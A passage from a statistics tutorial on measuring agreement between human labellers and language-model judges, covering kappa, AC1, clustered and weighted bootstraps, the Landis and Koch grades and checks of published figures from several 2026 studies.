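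A bootstrap over items also treats the labellers as fixed. The raters in *The Granularity Gap* had an average kappa of only 0.21 with one another on the original five-point scale, so different raters might have picked a different nine responses. The interval of 0.42 to 1.00 doesn't include that uncertainty. One simple check is to leave out each labeller in turn. When *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) did this with its human graders, Krippendorff's alpha stayed between 0.55 and 0.58.

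Formulas for the standard error are quicker than the bootstrap, but the common one for Fleiss' kappa doesn't give a valid confidence interval because it assumes that the labellers agree no more often than they would by chance. Gwet simulated samples of 10 to 50 subjects from a population with a known kappa of 0.56. The formula's "95%" intervals contained the true value only 56% to 60% of the time, compared with 93% to 95% for a corrected formula.

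### When items come in clusters

Resampling single items assumes that they are independent. Posts from one conversation often aren't, because sarcasm throughout a conversation can make a model mislabel many of its posts. Resampling whole conversations accounts for this. If the sample has 100 conversations, you draw 100 at random with replacement, keep every post in each one, and calculate kappa on all the posts together.

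Clustering multiplies the variance by about 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of items per cluster and *r* is the correlation between their contributions to the statistic. With ten posts per conversation and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8. The interval for Table C would then be about 1.7 times as wide and extend almost to zero.

In *OmniToM* (2026), a test of whether models can track what characters in a story believe, three people labeled beliefs from 21 stories. Its bootstrap resamples individual beliefs. Resampling whole stories would be safer, because a confusing story may cause disagreement about many of its beliefs. However, 21 stories are few for a reliable interval.

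Several responses to one prompt also form a cluster. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, Ariel and Laban (2026) studied "goal displacement", in which a chatbot comforts users instead of giving them the help they asked for. In one part of the study, seven versions of openly available models responded to the same 230 scenarios, and two other models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, judged all 1,610 responses. A bootstrap for the pooled agreement should draw 230 scenarios and keep all seven responses to each.

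A useful rule is to resample whatever a new study would collect afresh, such as prompts if it would write new ones. Pairs of personas need different treatment, as explained in the previous section.

### Planning by the number of yeses

When yes is rare, the total number of items is a poor guide to precision. Adding 3,000 posts that both labellers mark no would quadruple the size of Table C but barely narrow the interval for kappa. Adding 3,000 posts with the same mix as the first 1,000 would halve the interval's width, because they would include roughly 30 more shared yeses and 120 more disagreements.

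We would need about 2,500 posts to estimate Table C's kappa to within 0.1 either way, and each labeller would flag about 75 of them. We would need nearly 10,000 posts to estimate it to within 0.05. A small pilot can provide the rough yes-rates and overlap for this calculation.

A small random check may contain no rare cases. *Reading Between The Lines* (Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces simulated witnesses on which lawyers can practise questioning. Under pressure to accept blame, 297 of 300 witnesses who were meant to be cooperative stayed in character and avoided a full admission. Someone who checked a random 50 of these 300 by hand would have a 58% chance of seeing none of the three failures. If the sample contained no failures, perfect agreement on it would be no evidence that the checker and an automatic judge recognise the same failures.

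### Selected items and weights

Researchers often select items so as to include more of the rare ones. This saves labelling work, but it changes the statistics. Suppose that from Table C we keep all 50 posts that at least one labeller flagged, and a random 50 of the 950 that neither did:

| | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d* | Raw agreement | Kappa | Agreement on yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All posts** | 10, 20, 20, 950 | 96% | 0.31 | 33% |
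| **Selected posts** | 10, 20, 20, 50 | 60% | 0.05 | 33% |
| **Selected posts, weighted** | 10, 20, 20, 950 | 96% | 0.31 | 33% |

The labellers and their labels are the same in every row. Raw agreement and kappa fall because the selection keeps every disagreement but discards most of the agreements on "no". We kept 50 of the 950 unflagged posts, so counting each one 19 times restores the original figures. In general, an item's weight is one divided by its chance of selection, so researchers need to record that chance.

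Selection can also raise kappa. *Asking Back* (2026), a study of watermarks for chatbots, compared a model judge's verdicts with the majority vote of three people. To make kappa more stable when yes is rare, the study sampled equal numbers of the judge's yeses and noes. On one of the two criteria, the majority agreed with 94% of the judge's yeses and 90% of its noes, and kappa was 0.84.

That kappa describes the balanced set. Suppose the judge says yes to only 50 of 1,000 unselected answers, and people confirm its verdicts at the same rates as before. They would confirm 47 of the 50 yeses and overrule 95 of the 950 noes. Kappa would be 0.45, and agreement on yes would be 49%. The judge would miss two thirds of the answers that people mark yes, which is hard to see in the balanced set.

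Weighting corrects this bias but makes the estimate less precise. If people label all 50 of the judge's yeses and a random 50 of its 950 noes, each labeled no has a weight of 19. The kappa of 0.45 results if people overruled five of those 50 noes. Overruling four would give 0.51, and six would give 0.40. Labeling more of the judge's noes would narrow this range. A bootstrap should follow the same design, resampling the yeses and noes separately and then applying the weights.

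Ariel and Laban also selected items for a human check of their two judges, drawing 200 responses split about evenly between GPT-4.1's yes and no labels. GPT-4.1 had given a yes label to 47.7% of the 197 usable responses, compared with 30.9% of all 1,610 responses. The two authors gave a yes label to 28.4% and 24.9% of the same 197.

AC1 between GPT-4.1 and the authors' averaged scores was only 0.44. Ariel and Laban attribute this to the different yes-rates that the selection produced, not to disagreement about individual responses. But yes-rates this different mean that GPT-4.1 disagreed with each author on at least 19% of the responses. The selection made these disagreements more common in the sample, and weighting would show how common they are in the full set.

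### Repeated runs as a benchmark

A language model may label the same items differently on a second run, so agreement between two runs of one model is a useful benchmark for agreement between models. The first and second models in Table C have a kappa of 0.31. If two runs of the first model had a kappa of 0.35, the second model would agree with the first almost as well as a rerun would. If the two runs had a kappa of 0.95, the two models would clearly judge the posts differently. Both comparisons use the same items, so the rarity of yes affects them similarly.

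*Reliability without Validity* measured agreement between repeated runs for 17 model judges, with three to five runs per item. It set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and turned off caching, since stored answers would make a judge appear perfectly consistent. Repeated runs still didn't always match. Alpha between runs ranged from 0.89 to 0.99 on MT-Bench, where judges compare two chatbot answers, and from 0.84 to 0.98 on the harder JudgeBench.

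If the variation between runs is random and independent for the two models, we can estimate how much it lowers phi. Let *r*₁₁ and *r*₂₂ be the phi between two runs of each model, and *r*₁₂ the phi between single runs of different models. Then

correlation without run-to-run noise = *r*₁₂ / √(*r*₁₁*r*₂₂).

If phi is 0.31 between the two models, and 0.60 and 0.50 between repeated runs of each, the corrected phi is 0.31/√(0.60 × 0.50), or 0.57. It estimates how closely the models' probabilities of saying yes are related across items. The correction is unreliable when the phi between runs is low or uncertain, so a report should also give the uncorrected value.

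A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency of the 17 judges, with an alpha of 0.99 on MT-Bench and 0.98 on JudgeBench. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, it changed its verdict on 19% of MT-Bench items and 37% of JudgeBench items. Its kappa with the correct JudgeBench labels was only 0.29.

### The Landis and Koch grades

The full version of the scale mentioned earlier comes from Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*:

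| Kappa | Grade |
|---|---|
| **Below 0** | Poor |
| **0 to 0.20** | Slight |
| **0.21 to 0.40** | Fair |
| **0.41 to 0.60** | Moderate |
| **0.61 to 0.80** | Substantial |
| **0.81 to 1** | Almost perfect |

Landis and Koch called their divisions of the kappa scale "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients into four categories from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. Bland points out that what counts as good agreement depends on its use, and prefers Altman's version of the scale, in which a kappa of 0.70 is "good" instead of "substantial".

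The grades also don't show the effect of the yes-rate. Tables A, B and C have the same raw agreement, but their grades are "almost perfect", "substantial" and "fair".

The grades also fail to account for sample size. In an example from *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a coefficient of 0.50 is "moderate" on the scale but not statistically significant if it comes from two raters, two categories and ten subjects. The chapter proposes choosing the highest grade that the true value has more than a 95% probability of reaching. For Table C, the probability that kappa is at least "fair" is about 92%, so the grade drops to "slight". *Which value aspects are relevant for the evaluation of medical devices?* used this method and notes that it can give more cautious grades.

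Even with that adjustment, the grades don't suit AC1, as the catheter audit showed. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators answered yes 11.8% of the time when asked whether an answer was complete. Kappa was 0.41, or "moderate", and AC1 was 0.85, which would be "almost perfect" on the same scale. Annotators who answered yes at random at the same rate would have had an AC1 of about 0.74, which is "substantial". Agreement on yes, calculated from the published figures, was about 48%.

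Ariel and Laban use the scale this way. Pooled over all 1,610 responses, their two judges had an AC1 of 0.718, which they call substantial agreement. Kappa for the same yes/no labels was 0.549, or "moderate". They consider kappa too low because of "prevalence skew", and cite the judges' yes-rates of 30.9% for GPT-4.1 and 20.4% for Kimi-K2.

Those rates and either coefficient imply a raw agreement of about 82.5%. With the same raw agreement and yes-rates of 50%, kappa would be 0.65, so skew accounts for a difference of only about 0.10. Readers should also know that the judges differ in strictness. GPT-4.1 said yes to roughly 225 responses that Kimi-K2 said no to, while Kimi-K2 said yes to only about 56 that GPT-4.1 said no to. Even two unrelated judges with these yes-rates would have an AC1 of 0.37.

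The separate results for each model show how far the two coefficients can diverge:

| Model whose responses the judges labelled | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|
| **OLMo-2 7B Base** | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| **Mistral 7B v0.3 Instruct** | 0.48 | 0.87 |

On AC1, agreement would be "moderate" for the first model and "almost perfect" for the second. Kappa is nearly the same for both.

The low kappa doesn't overturn the study's main finding that OLMo-2 displaces users' goals less often after training on human preferences. The authors' own averaged scores also fell, from 6 of 25 responses for the base model to 1 of 25 after training. But with so few yeses, the human check supports the direction of the change better than its size.

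### Checking a published figure

A reader who has raw agreement and kappa can work out the chance agreement by rearranging kappa's formula:

chance agreement = (raw agreement − kappa) / (1 − kappa).

For Table C, chance agreement is (0.96 − 0.31)/(1 − 0.31), or 0.94. If the two yes-rates are similar, readers can also use chance agreement to estimate the rarer label's rate, even if the paper omits that rate. A value of 0.94 means that either the yes-rate or the no-rate is about 3%. When kappa is close to 1, rounding can change the result a lot.

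*Reliability without Validity* reports that, on MT-Bench, the raw agreement of 21 judges with people exceeded their kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, raw agreement was 0.849 and kappa was 0.511, which implies a chance agreement of (0.849 − 0.511)/(1 − 0.511), or 0.69.

The paper attributes the large gap to MT-Bench's balanced labels, arguing that balance raises chance agreement. But if people choose the first answer, the second answer and a tie equally often, chance agreement is exactly one third, whatever the judge does. The paper gives a baseline of about one third elsewhere. With that baseline, raw agreement of 0.849 would mean a kappa of 0.77, and the gap would be 8 points instead of 34. As shown earlier, chance agreement between yes/no labels also rises when one label is rare, not when the labels are balanced.

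The formula gives the chance agreement only if the paper computed raw agreement and kappa on the same items. The paper leaves items that people called ties out of its raw agreement but doesn't mention leaving them out of kappa, so we need to check this before calling 0.69 the chance agreement.

An invented example shows that this could explain the gap. Suppose people call 15% of comparisons ties and split the rest evenly between the two answers. A judge never declares a tie, chooses each answer half the time, and matches people on 85% of the comparisons they didn't call ties. Over all comparisons, it matches them on only 72%. Chance agreement is 42.5%, so kappa is 0.52. Combining this kappa with the 85% gives an implied chance agreement of 0.69, the same as for Gemini.

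In RewardBench, another test in the study, judges choose between two answers, and the reference labels have no ties. The same calculation for Gemini gives 0.57 there, much closer to the expected 0.50. The study's advice to report kappa beside raw agreement is still sound, but its MT-Bench gaps don't reliably measure how much agreement is due to chance.

### A minimum report

Suppose Table C came from a simple random sample of one week's posts on a platform, with no more than one post per user. A minimum report would contain the following:

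| | Table C |
|---|---|
| **Counts** | Both yes 10, only the first 20, only the second 20, neither 950 |
| **Yes-rates** | 3.0% and 3.0% |
| **Raw agreement** | 96.0% |
| **Agreement on yes** | 33% |
| **Agreement on no** | 98% |
| **Cohen's kappa** | 0.31 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.46, from 10,000 bootstrap resamples of posts) |
| **Sampling** | 1,000 posts drawn at random from one week, at most one per user, unweighted |

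Another chance-corrected coefficient can replace kappa if it suits the question better. If the researchers selected items by their labels, the report should give the selection rule, the weights, and both the unweighted and weighted counts. If the items come in clusters, it should give the number of clusters and state that the bootstrap resampled whole clusters. *EditPropBench* (2026), which tests whether models carry a factual change through a whole scientific manuscript, also publishes its bootstrap's random seed, the interval for each subset of items, and the raters' raw labels, so that others can repeat the calculation.
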